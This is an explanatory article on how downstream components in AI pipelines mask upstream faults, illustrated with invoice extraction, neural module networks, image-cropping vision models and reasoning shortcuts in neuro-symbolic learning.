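# How later stages of an AI system can hide faults in earlier ones

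## How a later stage can hide a broken part

Many AI systems are chains in which each part works on the output of an earlier one. For example, a search module may pass documents to a language model that writes an answer, or a statistical model may pass a risk score to an official who makes a decision. A later part can make up for an earlier part's mistakes, by design or by accident. The final result then looks sound, and anyone who judges the system only by its results will miss the fault.

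Suppose a company receives its suppliers' invoices as scanned pages and uses two programs to process them. The first, the extractor, reads the total due from each page. The second, the checker, reads the line items (the goods and services and their prices), adds them up, adds the tax and compares the result with the extractor's total. If the two differ, the checker's sum goes to the payment system. For example, an invoice lists goods at €60 and €40 plus 20% tax, so the company owes €120. The extractor reads the €100 subtotal, one line above the total, by mistake. The checker calculates €120, and the company pays the supplier the right amount.

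The extractor and the checker are *components*, parts of a system that each have their own input, output and intended job. A component can also be a software tool, an agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) or a person. Data flow from the extractor, which is *upstream*, to the checker, which is *downstream*. The extractor's €100 is a *fault*, a departure from a component's intended job, whether or not the final output suffers. The share of invoices that the company pays correctly is an *end-to-end metric*, a score computed only from the system's final output. *Masking* occurs when a component is faulty but the end-to-end metric shows little or no sign of it because something downstream compensates, as happens with this invoice. The *recovery rate* is the share of faulty upstream outputs after which the final output is still correct.

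Older fields use similar terms. The textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) distinguishes a fault (an underlying defect) from an error (a wrong value it causes) and a failure (a wrong result at a module's interface), and adds that one part's failure counts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. The recovery rate corresponds to coverage, which *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines as the probability that a protective technique works given that a fault has occurred. Software testers speak of failed error propagation when a bug corrupts a program's internal data but not its output. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) lists "error masking", "fault masking" and "coincidental correctness" among the other names for this, and notes that researchers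 also use one name for different things.

### What the final score reveals about the extractor

An invoice can end up wrong in two ways. The extractor may misread the total and the checker fail to recover it, or the extractor may be right and the checker spoil a good total, for instance by misreading a line item. Write *f* for the extractor's error rate, *r* for the recovery rate and *e* for the checker's error rate on sound input. Then

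final error = *f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*e*

With *e* at 0.01, two extractors of very different quality give these results:

| Recovery rate | Extractor wrong on 20% of invoices | Extractor wrong on 2% of invoices |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.9 | 2.8% final error | 1.2% final error |
| *r* = 0.3 | 14.8% final error | 2.4% final error |

At a recovery rate of 0.9, a tenfold difference between the extractors shrinks to 1.6 percentage points. On a test set of 100 invoices, that is about three wrong payments against one, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the suppliers then switch to summary invoices without line items, the checker can still use a printed subtotal and tax where it finds them, but *r* falls to 0.3. Neither extractor has changed, but one system now gets about one payment in seven wrong, while the other is still above 97% correct.

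The formula can be rearranged as final error = *e* + *f*(1 − *r* − *e*). Each extra point of extractor error therefore adds 0.09 points to the final error when *r* is 0.9, and 0.69 points when *r* is 0.3. When *r* is 0.99, the final error does not depend on the extractor's error rate. The final error alone is also not enough to work out how often the extractor fails. A final error of 2.8% could come from an extractor that fails on 20% of invoices with a checker that recovers 90% of the mistakes, or from an extractor that fails on 2% with a checker that recovers only 9%. To tell these cases apart, someone has to look at the extractor's output.

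The figures are invented, but an error rate of 20% is plausible. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports arithmetic validation errors of 20% for a method built on layout analysis and 5% for one built on a language model. A recovery rate of 0.9 looks optimistic for an automatic checker. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline in commercial use whose validator tests whether subtotal plus tax equals the total and whether the line items match the header. In a sample of 100 documents, 90.0% had every required field correct without the validator, 92.5% with it, and 98.5% once human reviewers also corrected extractions. If the validator introduced no errors into correct documents, it recovered a quarter of the faulty ones, and the validator and reviewers together recovered 85%. The sample is small, but human reviewers evidently did most of the masking in this pipeline.

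The checker's own error rate may be higher than 0.01. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) relabelled two collections of receipts by hand and then ran arithmetic checks on the human labels. The checks failed for 3.5% of the documents in one collection and 4.5% in the other. Most failures occurred because the software had confused decimal points with commas. Other receipts gave a discount only as a percentage, had faded, or contained the shop's own arithmetic mistakes. A checker that overrode the total whenever a check failed would have an *e* of around 0.04. At *r* = 0.9 the two extractors would then give final errors of 5.2% and 4.1%, so the system would be less accurate than before and the extractors even harder to tell apart.

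### Four sources of compensation

The checker in the example has *a second route to the original information* because it can calculate the total from the line items on the page, without relying on the extractor's total. The second route has to be separate from the first. In Hemmer and colleagues' system, a program fills in fields that the language model failed to extract, so a missing total becomes the sum of the line items. The next check then compares that sum with itself and passes. When they ran Pixtral-12B on one of the receipt collections without first training it on that collection, 44% of its extractions passed all the system's checks. These checks required the correct format, values that appear word for word in the scanned text, and consistent arithmetic, but only 4.5% of the extractions that passed had every field right.

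A later stage can also learn to compensate for a fault when it is trained on the faulty output. Suppose an extractor always returns the subtotal before tax, and developers train a downstream model to predict the correct payments from the extractor's outputs. The model learns to add the 20% tax, so the payments are right even though the extractor is wrong on every taxed invoice.

*Prior knowledge* is a third source. A language model that receives a garbled supplier name can often restore it because the name was common in its training data. Hemmer and colleagues' program does something similar with a fixed rule, assigning default values, typically 0 or 1, to fields that receipts rarely show, such as commission and prior balance. This works for ordinary documents, but if an invoice has an unusual commission and the extractor misses it, the usual value is filled in and the result looks normal.

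Finally, *the final answer may be so coarse* that different intermediate values lead to it. Suppose the company only needs to know whether an invoice exceeds €1,000 and so requires a manager's signature. An extractor that turns €470 into €740 causes no visible harm, although no later component has corrected the error. The computer scientists Clark and Hierons measure this loss of detail by what they call squeeziness, *H(I)* − *H(O)*, which is the entropy of a function's inputs minus the entropy of its outputs. Entropy is the uncertainty about a value, in bits. If invoice totals took 1,024 equally likely values, half of them above the limit, a total would carry 10 bits and the sign-off decision 1 bit, so the step would discard 9 bits. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) reports that Clark and Hierons found a strong correlation between squeeziness and fault masking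 in programs. By the same reasoning, many different wrong intermediate steps can still lead an AI system to the right answer on a yes-or-no or multiple-choice test.

These sources fail under different conditions. The model that adds 20% has *learned compensation*, which a component acquires through training or experience with the faulty component and which therefore depends on the fault staying the same. It works without the line items, but any change in the extractor's pattern of errors can make its correction wrong. The checker that adds up the page uses *run-time compensation*, which works out each case from other available information. It can handle a new kind of misreading, but it fails when the line items are missing. Prior knowledge falls between the two. The model acquired it in training, but not from the extractor's mistakes, so it may still work when the extractor changes. Coarse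 answers hide a fault only until someone asks a question that requires more detail.

### Masking on purpose

For decades, engineers have built systems that mask faults. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a computer receive the same input, and a device called a voter passes on any result that at least two copies share. If each copy works with probability *R* and the copies fail independently, the trio works with probability *R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*), which equals 3*R*² − 2*R*³. For *R* = 0.999, Saltzer and Kaashoek calculate 0.999997, so the chance of failure drops from one in a thousand to about three in a million.

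The gain lasts only while all three copies work. After one fails, the output is as good as before, but both survivors now have to be right, which has probability *R*², or about 0.998. The trio is now less reliable than a single computer, and you can't tell this from its output. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking conceals a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal" loss of redundancy, and say that practical designs therefore usually combine it with error detection. For example, a voter can raise an alert whenever one copy disagrees with the others. Saltzer and Kaashoek want the system to log every error it masks and somebody to read the log. They remark that the hard part is motivating people to check something that seems to be working.

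Butler Lampson, who helped design computers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in the early 1970s, tells a story of how error correction hid faulty memory chips. His group built a machine named MAXC from a new, untested Intel memory chip and, as a precaution, added circuits that corrected any single wrong bit in a word of memory. The designers saw no memory errors, concluded that the chips were excellent, and used them again in their next computer, the Alto, with circuits that could detect an error but not correct it. The Alto ran flawlessly for several months. Then its users installed Bravo, a text editor that filled about half the memory with the screen image, and memory errors became frequent. Certain patterns of bits disturbed the chips, and Bravo was the first program to produce enough of them. When the designers went back to MAXC, they found that its software had logged only the errors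 that the circuits could not correct. The chips had occasionally failed there too, but the circuits had corrected those errors without leaving a record.

### Is masking just robustness?

Hiding a fault in this way can be seen as ordinary robustness, since the supplier still received €120. No large system has perfect parts, and good engineering gets right answers out of imperfect ones. According to the end-to-end argument in system design, a more principled version of this view, a lower part need not deal with errors at all, because only the higher layer can tell whether an error matters. Saltzer and Kaashoek reply that designers can choose where to mask an error, but should detect it where it happens, before it contaminates other data.

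Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, concede that software on a network must withstand defects in the software at the other end. But they oppose tolerating faulty input silently, because the flaws then become permanent. In their example, some servers using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, broke off the connection if a client's opening message ended in an empty field. Those servers were widespread, so the makers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid triggering the bug, and every later client had to do the same.

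The objection is right about the invoice that has already been paid. Masking causes three problems later. Their severity in AI systems has to be measured, because the invoice figures are made up and the Alto's trouble was with memory chips.

One risk is that the system fails when conditions change. The weaker extractor's system went from 2.8% to 14.8% final error when the line items vanished, and the Alto's memory failed when a new editor arrived. Such failures may also take time to notice, because a later component can keep producing well-formed output from bad input. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 incidents in AI systems with several components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. Operators took 4.2 days on average to find these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a routine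 job changed the model that indexes documents for search but not the matching model for queries, and for nine days a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents. The final answers were wrong in these incidents, and comparing them with correct answers would have exposed the failures, so these were not cases of masking. But they suggest how long a failure can last once a later stage no longer compensates for a fault.

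Fixing the earlier part can also make the final output wrong. If someone repairs the extractor that always returned the subtotal, the model trained to add 20% will turn a correct €120 into €144.

A hidden fault can also lead people to blame or credit the wrong part. MAXC's designers credited the chips with the work of the correction circuits, which led to problems in the Alto. Voting can also misdirect blame. If two of three computers share a design mistake and fail in the same way, the voter accepts their wrong result and flags the one sound machine for repair. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a similar danger in chains of neural networks. A test of the whole chain can show that it failed but not which component caused the failure, and the first component to fail its own check may only have received a subtle error from further upstream. In the invoice system, the checker visibly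 stops working when the line items disappear. A team that saw only the final score would probably try to improve the checker, although the extractor had been misreading one invoice in five from the start.

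## Neural module networks whose modules do not do their named jobs

Unlike the programmers of the invoice checker, who decided what each part would do, the designers of a neural module network only name the parts and connect them. Training determines what the parts actually do. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced these networks for answering questions about pictures. The software parses a question's grammar and assembles a matching network. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. Further modules shift the circle marks upward, keep their overlap with the red marks and check whether anything is left. Other questions reuse the same modules, so a network could in principle answer a question that combines familiar steps in a new way.

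Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on questions, pictures and final answers, without labels for the steps in between. They wrote that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". Five years later, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues compared the modules' outputs with human labels in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) and found that this specialisation often does not arise. They called a network module-wise faithful if each module performs the operation it is named after.

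### Why right answers leave a module's job open

One of their examples is the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes the program

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The program runs from the inside out. An object detector proposes 36 bounding boxes (rectangles that may contain an object) in each picture, and `find[dogs]` gives every box a probability of containing a dog. `filter[black]` scores each box for "black" and multiplies the box's probability by that score. `count` turns each list of probabilities into a number, and `equal` compares the two numbers. If there are two dogs and one is black, the numbers should be 2 and 1, and the answer is False.

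A network might run `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))` on a picture of three dogs, two of them black. It gets the correct number, 2, if `find` selects all three dogs and `filter` drops the one that isn't black. It also gets 2 if `find` selects only the black dogs and `filter` passes them on unchanged, or if `find` selects every object and `filter` selects the black dogs. If `count` has access to the picture, the earlier modules can output almost anything and the answer can still be correct. Training rewards all these solutions equally because it only scores the final answer.

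Other training sentences rule out some of the solutions. A `find[dogs]` module that returns only black dogs will fail on "There are three dogs" unless its output can depend on which sentence it is processing, and it often can.

### Comparing the modules with human labels

Subramanian and colleagues used two tasks. In NLVR2, a system sees two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true of them. In DROP, it reads a passage, often a report of an American football game, and answers questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They collected gold intermediate labels, which are human-checked records of what each module should have output, for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions. They supplied the correct programs for this evaluation so that parsing mistakes would not count against the modules.

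For the photographs, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should select. A module selects a box by giving it a probability above 0.5. A selected box counts as correct if its overlap with an annotated box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Perfect modules would have averaged an F1 of 0.89 rather than 1, because the detector does not propose a suitable box for every object.

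| Network on NLVR2 | Answer accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, decontextualised words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, module supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

LXMERT is the pretrained model that supplies the modular networks with image and word features. The other names refer to `count` module designs and remedies, which the next part explains. Anyone choosing a modular network by accuracy would pick Layer-count, which has the worst modules. The most faithful network is 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count, but its module F1 is four times as high, though still only about half of the ceiling.

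The size of this gap depends on the scoring. The researchers computed F1 for each example and then averaged, so an example with perfect precision and no recall contributes zero. That is why Layer-count averaged 0.39 on both precision and recall but only 0.11 on F1. When they scored each use of a module separately, Layer-count got 0.39 and the most faithful network 0.55, against a ceiling of 0.92, which keeps the order the same but makes the difference smaller. Some of the shortfall also comes from objects that are rare or hard to box. For example, `find` averaged 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. The F1 scores don't give a recovery rate because they cover both right and wrong answers.

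### How work moves from one module to another

The Layer-count module weights each box's visual features by the box's probability, adds them up and feeds the result to a small neural network. LXMERT computes these features from the picture and the sentence together, so they can contain everything needed to count black dogs without `find` or `filter`. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes and `count` still returned the correct count of three. Like the invoice checker, this module has another way to get the original information, though in this case it was unplanned.

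Sum-count adds up the probabilities. It has no trainable parameters and no access to the picture, so it can't learn to make up for a bad `find`, and training can correct a wrong total only by changing the earlier modules. Module F1 rises to 0.28, but accuracy falls by 2.8 points, perhaps partly because the sum is crude. Two overlapping boxes around one dog count as two dogs, and twenty boxes with a 5% probability each count as one dog even if there is none. Graph-count learns to discount overlapping and improbable boxes with fewer than 300 parameters, still without access to the picture. It recovers 1.2 points of accuracy at the same F1.

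Restricting `count` in this way leaves it with one fewer way to hide faults in earlier modules, but it can still produce the right total from the wrong boxes. Even a completely fixed rule can give right answers when the concepts it receives are wrong.

Word vectors can also shift work from one module to another. LXMERT represents each word by a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. In "black dogs", the vector for "dogs" may also carry "black", so `find[dogs]` can select only the black ones and leave `filter` with nothing to do. To prevent this, the researchers blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use. This raised Graph-count's F1 from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. In one picture, the original `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas were eating. With the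 other words blanked out, it found them. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, describes the same risk for an earlier network, where a module meant to find things to the left of a cube could learn to find only the red ones.

A missing module can have a similar effect. The DROP program `find-max-num(find[touchdown])` finds all the touchdowns and then picks the longest. Without `find-max-num`, `find` has to return the longest touchdown by itself.

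For DROP, Subramanian and colleagues measured faithfulness by adding up −log *p* over the passages a module should have selected, where *p* is the probability the module gave each one. A lower score means a more faithful module. If `find` should select all three touchdowns in a report, the best possible score is 3.3 (using natural logarithms), which it gets by dividing its probability equally among them. A `find` that puts 98% on the longest touchdown and 1% on each of the others scores 9.2.

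When the researchers removed the sorting and comparison modules, the network scored 8.4 (lower is better), which they call a significant deterioration. That is worse than the 6.5 of a network that had these modules and was also supervised on some module outputs, but better than the 11.2 of a network that had all its modules and no such supervision. The comparison with 6.5 therefore isolates the effect of removing the modules only if the reduced network was also supervised, which the paper does not state. The score for `find` worsened, as expected, from 7.6 to 9.6.

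The researchers also tested a module called `extract-answer`, which reads the answer directly from the passage and skips the intermediate steps. Including it in networks that had to learn their programs without examples raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 F1 (on DROP, F1 measures the overlap between the given and the correct answer). But the faithfulness score worsened from 6.9 to 9.5 (lower is better). Whenever the network chose this shortcut, the other modules received no training.

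### Supervising the modules

The more direct remedy is to supervise the modules' outputs. For NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues first trained `find` and `filter` on labelled boxes from another dataset, GQA, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?". This raised Graph-count's F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy. For DROP, they used simple rules to guess which numbers and dates `find-num` and `find-date` should return, and trained the modules to match. The overall faithfulness score, where lower is better, improved from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. `find` improved from 13.7 to 7.6 although it had received no labels of its own, so supervising one module can evidently constrain the modules that feed it.

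Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) avoided the expense of labels in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*. "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both need a list of the field goals. The researchers added questions such as "What were the field goals?" and penalised the network whenever `find` gave different outputs for questions that share this step, so nobody had to supply the correct list.

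One of their experiments, which used only questions about minimums, maximums and counts, exposed a masked fault. The ordinary network scored 82.1 F1 on minimum and maximum questions and 36.2 on counts. For "longest" questions, `find` had learned to select the longest field goal directly, which did not hurt the answers. Counting questions need the whole list, which `find` had not learned to produce for them. A developer who saw only the two scores would probably have tried to repair `count`. When the researchers made `find` consistent across all three types of question, the count score rose to 58.8 and the minimum and maximum score to 85.4.

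Consistency between only the maximum and count questions helped much less, raising the count score to 43.0. `find` could satisfy that constraint by returning the longest field goal for the added question too, so its two outputs agreed but were both wrong.

### Do faithful modules generalise better?

If modules do their named jobs, they should work in new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 in three ways. They trained networks on short programs and tested them on longer ones, trained with at most one `filter` and tested with two or more, and tested a pair of modules that had never occurred together in training. Faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful of the three they compared, Layer-count, tended to do best.

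On DROP they found the opposite. They trained a network on questions involving "maximum" and "greater than", then tested it on "minimum" and "less than", giving it the correct programs. It scored 32.3 F1 without module supervision and 78.3 with it.

A likely explanation is that Layer-count compensates at run time, while the unsupervised DROP network relies on compensation learned in training. Layer-count still has the features of every box when the program gets longer, so it can still bypass `find`. But if `find` has learned to return only the longest touchdown, a later module that looks for the shortest does not receive it. The DROP result may overstate the benefit of faithfulness, because the supervision also gave the network extra information about numbers and dates.

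Gupta and colleagues' results agree with those of the DROP experiment. Consistency training raised the F1 score from 29.5 to 47.2 on arithmetic programs of a kind absent from training. Berlot-Attwell reports that rearranged modules also failed in Tensor-NMN, a network that had learned to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solids. It failed on new types of question even with the correct programs. A related network, Vector-NMN, whose modules pass much smaller outputs to each other, generalised almost perfectly to all but one of the new question types. Berlot-Attwell cautions that the size of these outputs may not be the reason, because Vector-NMN's modules also share weights and receive the image directly.

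### Programs written by language models

More recent systems often avoid training the modules together. A language model writes a short program that calls ready-made vision models, for instance an object detector and a model that answers simple questions about a picture. The vision models cannot take over each other's work during training, but the program itself can be wrong. Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, examined 100 programs by the language model CodeLlama-7B that had given correct answers to questions from GQA. A third of the programs were incorrect, and 23 needed significant rewriting. (The paper's introduction once gives 33% as the share of correct programs, but its other figures fit only if 33% were incorrect.)

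To catch such programs, they had a language model write descriptions of new pictures and the answers a correct program should give. An image generator made the pictures, and the system chose whichever of five candidate programs passed the most of these tests. Two programmers graded programs that had answered correctly, and judged 77% fully correct without this selection and 86% with it. These figures are rough, since the two graders often disagreed about the exact grade and about a quarter of the generated tests were wrong.

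Studies that start from a system's errors report different results. *Visual Programming* (2022), which describes an early system of this type called VisProg, found that incorrect programs were the main source of errors on GQA, affecting 16% of samples. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) found very few incorrect programs in VisProg and attributed most errors to the vision models. Neither result contradicts Panagopoulou and colleagues, who used a different language model and looked only at right answers. Counting the causes of wrong answers leaves out every incorrect program that happens to produce a right answer.

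### Models that zoom in without looking

Another group of systems, vision-language models that "think with images", choose parts of a picture to crop and enlarge before they answer, and people can check these intermediate outputs. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked the crops of two such models on V\*, a test that asks about small objects in large pictures. They used GPT-4o to judge whether any of a model's crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. For the other correct answers, the crops had missed the object, and the model must have relied on the full picture or guessed from the answer options.

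Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for crops that contain useful evidence. This new form of module supervision made CodeV's crops much more relevant with no loss of accuracy, but it supervised only the choice of crop. A year later, *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models use what they crop. It replaced each model's first crop with one that certainly contained the object or one that certainly did not, and examined the text the model produced next.

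DeepEyes falsely detected the object in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV did so in only 0.7%, but missed the object in 87.9% of the crops that contained it. The swap does not explain these misses, because CodeV's miss rate was nearly as high with its own crops (84.1%). Yet the two models were about equally accurate on V\*, at 85.6% for DeepEyes and 84.8% for CodeV. Both models cropped on more than 94% of questions, but access to the cropping tool never added more than 3.0 points to their accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

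Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions are too easy, because a model that can answer from the whole picture can misread the crop and still be right. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V\* without the zoom tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the share of irrelevant crops in which it claimed to see the object rose from 51.7% to 100%. They therefore trained a model on questions that it answered more accurately when given the correct crop, and repeated this selection as the model improved. They also rewarded it for answering directly when it didn't need to zoom. On 94.5% of the swapped crops, the resulting model, FaithTWI, correctly judged whether the object was present. It answered 90.1% of the V\* questions correctly.

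These experiments mostly used models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, so the rates may differ for larger systems. On another test with very large pictures, FaithTWI scored 77.3% with the cropping tool and 71.5% without it, so a broken cropping tool would noticeably lower its final score.

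## Rule-based reasoning that gives right answers from wrong concepts

Fixed rules can turn wrong inputs into right answers, even though they cannot take over another component's work as the learned modules in a neural module network can. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, an upstream neural network gives a probability for each named concept in the input, such as "pedestrian" or "red light" in a picture from a car's camera. A downstream component then applies rules that people wrote in advance, such as "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Developers usually train the network on only pictures and correct answers, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive.

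DeepProbLog, the best-known system of this type, calculates the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. Suppose a picture shows a red light and an empty road, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2. The car should go only if both are absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. If the network swapped the two numbers, "stop" would still get 0.92. Training only raises the probability of the correct answer, so it does not correct the swap.

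*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. The rules can hide the network's mistakes because several combinations of concepts give the same answer, and training can settle on any of them. The rules themselves do not adapt to those mistakes.

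### A network that gets every bit wrong

Suppose each input shows two bits, and the answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A network that reports the opposite of every bit produces these results:

| True bits | Reported bits | XOR: correct / given | AND: correct / given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
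| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

The network gets 100% of the XOR answers right despite getting every bit wrong. The recovery rate is 1, so the end-to-end metric doesn't reveal the fault. If a developer then reuses the network for AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, accuracy on the four equally likely inputs falls to 50%. Changing only the rule has halved the recovery rate.

Only some second tasks would have exposed the fault. Accuracy is still 100% on "Are the two bits equal?", because flipping both bits doesn't change the answer, but it is 0% on "Is the first bit 1?"

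### Pedestrians, red lights and handwritten digits

In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject first released in 2025, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give an example with higher stakes. A car's network confuses pedestrians with red lights, but the car still stops whenever it should. Someone then installs the network in an autonomous ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians on the road.

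A shortcut does no harm if people only need accurate answers that comply with the rules. It can cause problems if the learned concepts are reused in another task, and it can also make explanations wrong. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still stop, but it would report a red light as its reason when there is only a pedestrian. Shortcuts also undermine formal verification. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the network detects a pedestrian, but this proves little about real pedestrians if the network's "pedestrian" concept means something else.

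Their other main example is adding handwritten digits. The network has to identify the digit in each of two images, and a rule adds the two digits. Suppose the training set has only two examples: a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right (3 + 6 and 1 + 4) even though it misidentifies all four digits.

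Real networks learn such misreadings. In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues used the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark, which contains only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can swap even digits for odd ones and still get the right sum, since a 4 and an 8 make 12, but so do a 5 and a 7. The researchers tested DeepProbLog and two related systems: Logic Tensor Networks, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, and Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules but leaves the final answer to a neural layer.

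| System | F1 on sums | F1 on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |

DeepProbLog's lower score on sums might have prompted someone to investigate. The other two systems look almost perfect.

The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4% F1 on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. For some actions, the network predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene. Some of the shortfall on concepts must have other causes, because even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3% on them.

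### When answers determine the concepts

The central result concerns a network flexible enough to learn any mapping from pictures to concepts. If the rules give the same answer for two different concept combinations, correct answers cannot determine the concepts, even with unlimited training data. The concepts are then not identifiable, meaning that the training data leave more than one possible solution.

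The 2023 paper shows how to count the alternatives. Let *g* be a true combination of concepts, α(*g*) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rule that turns a combination into an answer. A mapping α fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

One such α is the correct mapping, and the rest are shortcuts. For XOR, two combinations (0, 0 and 1, 1) give the answer 0, so the network can report either one for each, in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The other two combinations also allow 4 ways, so 4 × 4 = 16 mappings fit and 15 are shortcuts. For "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", three of the four combinations mean "stop", so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit and 26 are shortcuts. If the answer were twice the first bit plus the second, all four combinations would have different answers and there would be no shortcuts.

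If the count is zero, a DeepProbLog network that fits the answers perfectly must also have the right concepts. The proof assumes that each picture has only one correct combination of concepts and that each combination leads to only one answer.

Limiting what the network can learn also reduces the number of shortcuts. If the same small network has to process each bit separately, only one of the 15 XOR shortcuts remains, the one that flips both bits. For digit sums, none remain if the training set includes every pair. Two copies of the same digit have to add up to twice that digit, so the network must get each digit right. This holds even though a sum alone doesn't always determine its digits (ten pairs add up to 9).

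Marconato and colleagues confirmed this by training networks on all 100 pairs and keeping only the networks that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Of the networks that processed both images together, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. None of the networks that processed each image separately had learned one. Separate processing did not prevent shortcuts in the MNIST-EvenOdd experiment, however, because so many pairs were missing.

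### How symmetries produce the alternatives

A rule has a symmetry if swapping certain concepts leaves all its answers unchanged, as flipping both bits does for XOR. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the search for shortcuts as a puzzle in which each image needs a label and the rules limit which labels are possible. It mostly considers solutions that use each label exactly once.

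In one of their examples, four images show the digits 0 to 3. The first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. The first and last can be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, and the middle two can take the remaining digits in either order. That makes eight solutions, seven of them shortcuts. Giving the network the first digit leaves two solutions, and giving it the second as well leaves one.

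Takemura and colleagues prove that rules can guarantee the right labels only if swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but that this condition is not sufficient. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each digit to be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but labeling the images 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1 satisfies all the rules. Knowing one digit is enough to rule out these wrong labelings.

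They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. In practice, their program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. MNIST-EvenOdd has 35 shortcuts, but only one uses every digit exactly once. BDD-OIA reached the 10,000 limit, but the researchers tested it with only a few invented examples, and a full training set would probably rule out many of these shortcuts.

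A second program removed shortcuts by setting labels to their correct values one at a time. It needed one or two labels on the digit and bit benchmarks. On BDD-OIA it needed 21, one for every concept, so the rules added nothing to what the labels provided. On SDD-OIA, a related driving benchmark, the program hadn't succeeded after 100 rounds.

### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies train the network with more than correct answers. *Reconstruction* trains a second network to redraw the input from the reported concepts, which is difficult if the first network reports both 2 and 5 as 4. *Entropy regularisation* encourages the network to use all the concept names about equally often. Neither method prevents the network from consistently swapping names, as with the flipped bits. *Concept labels* give the network the correct concepts for some of the images.

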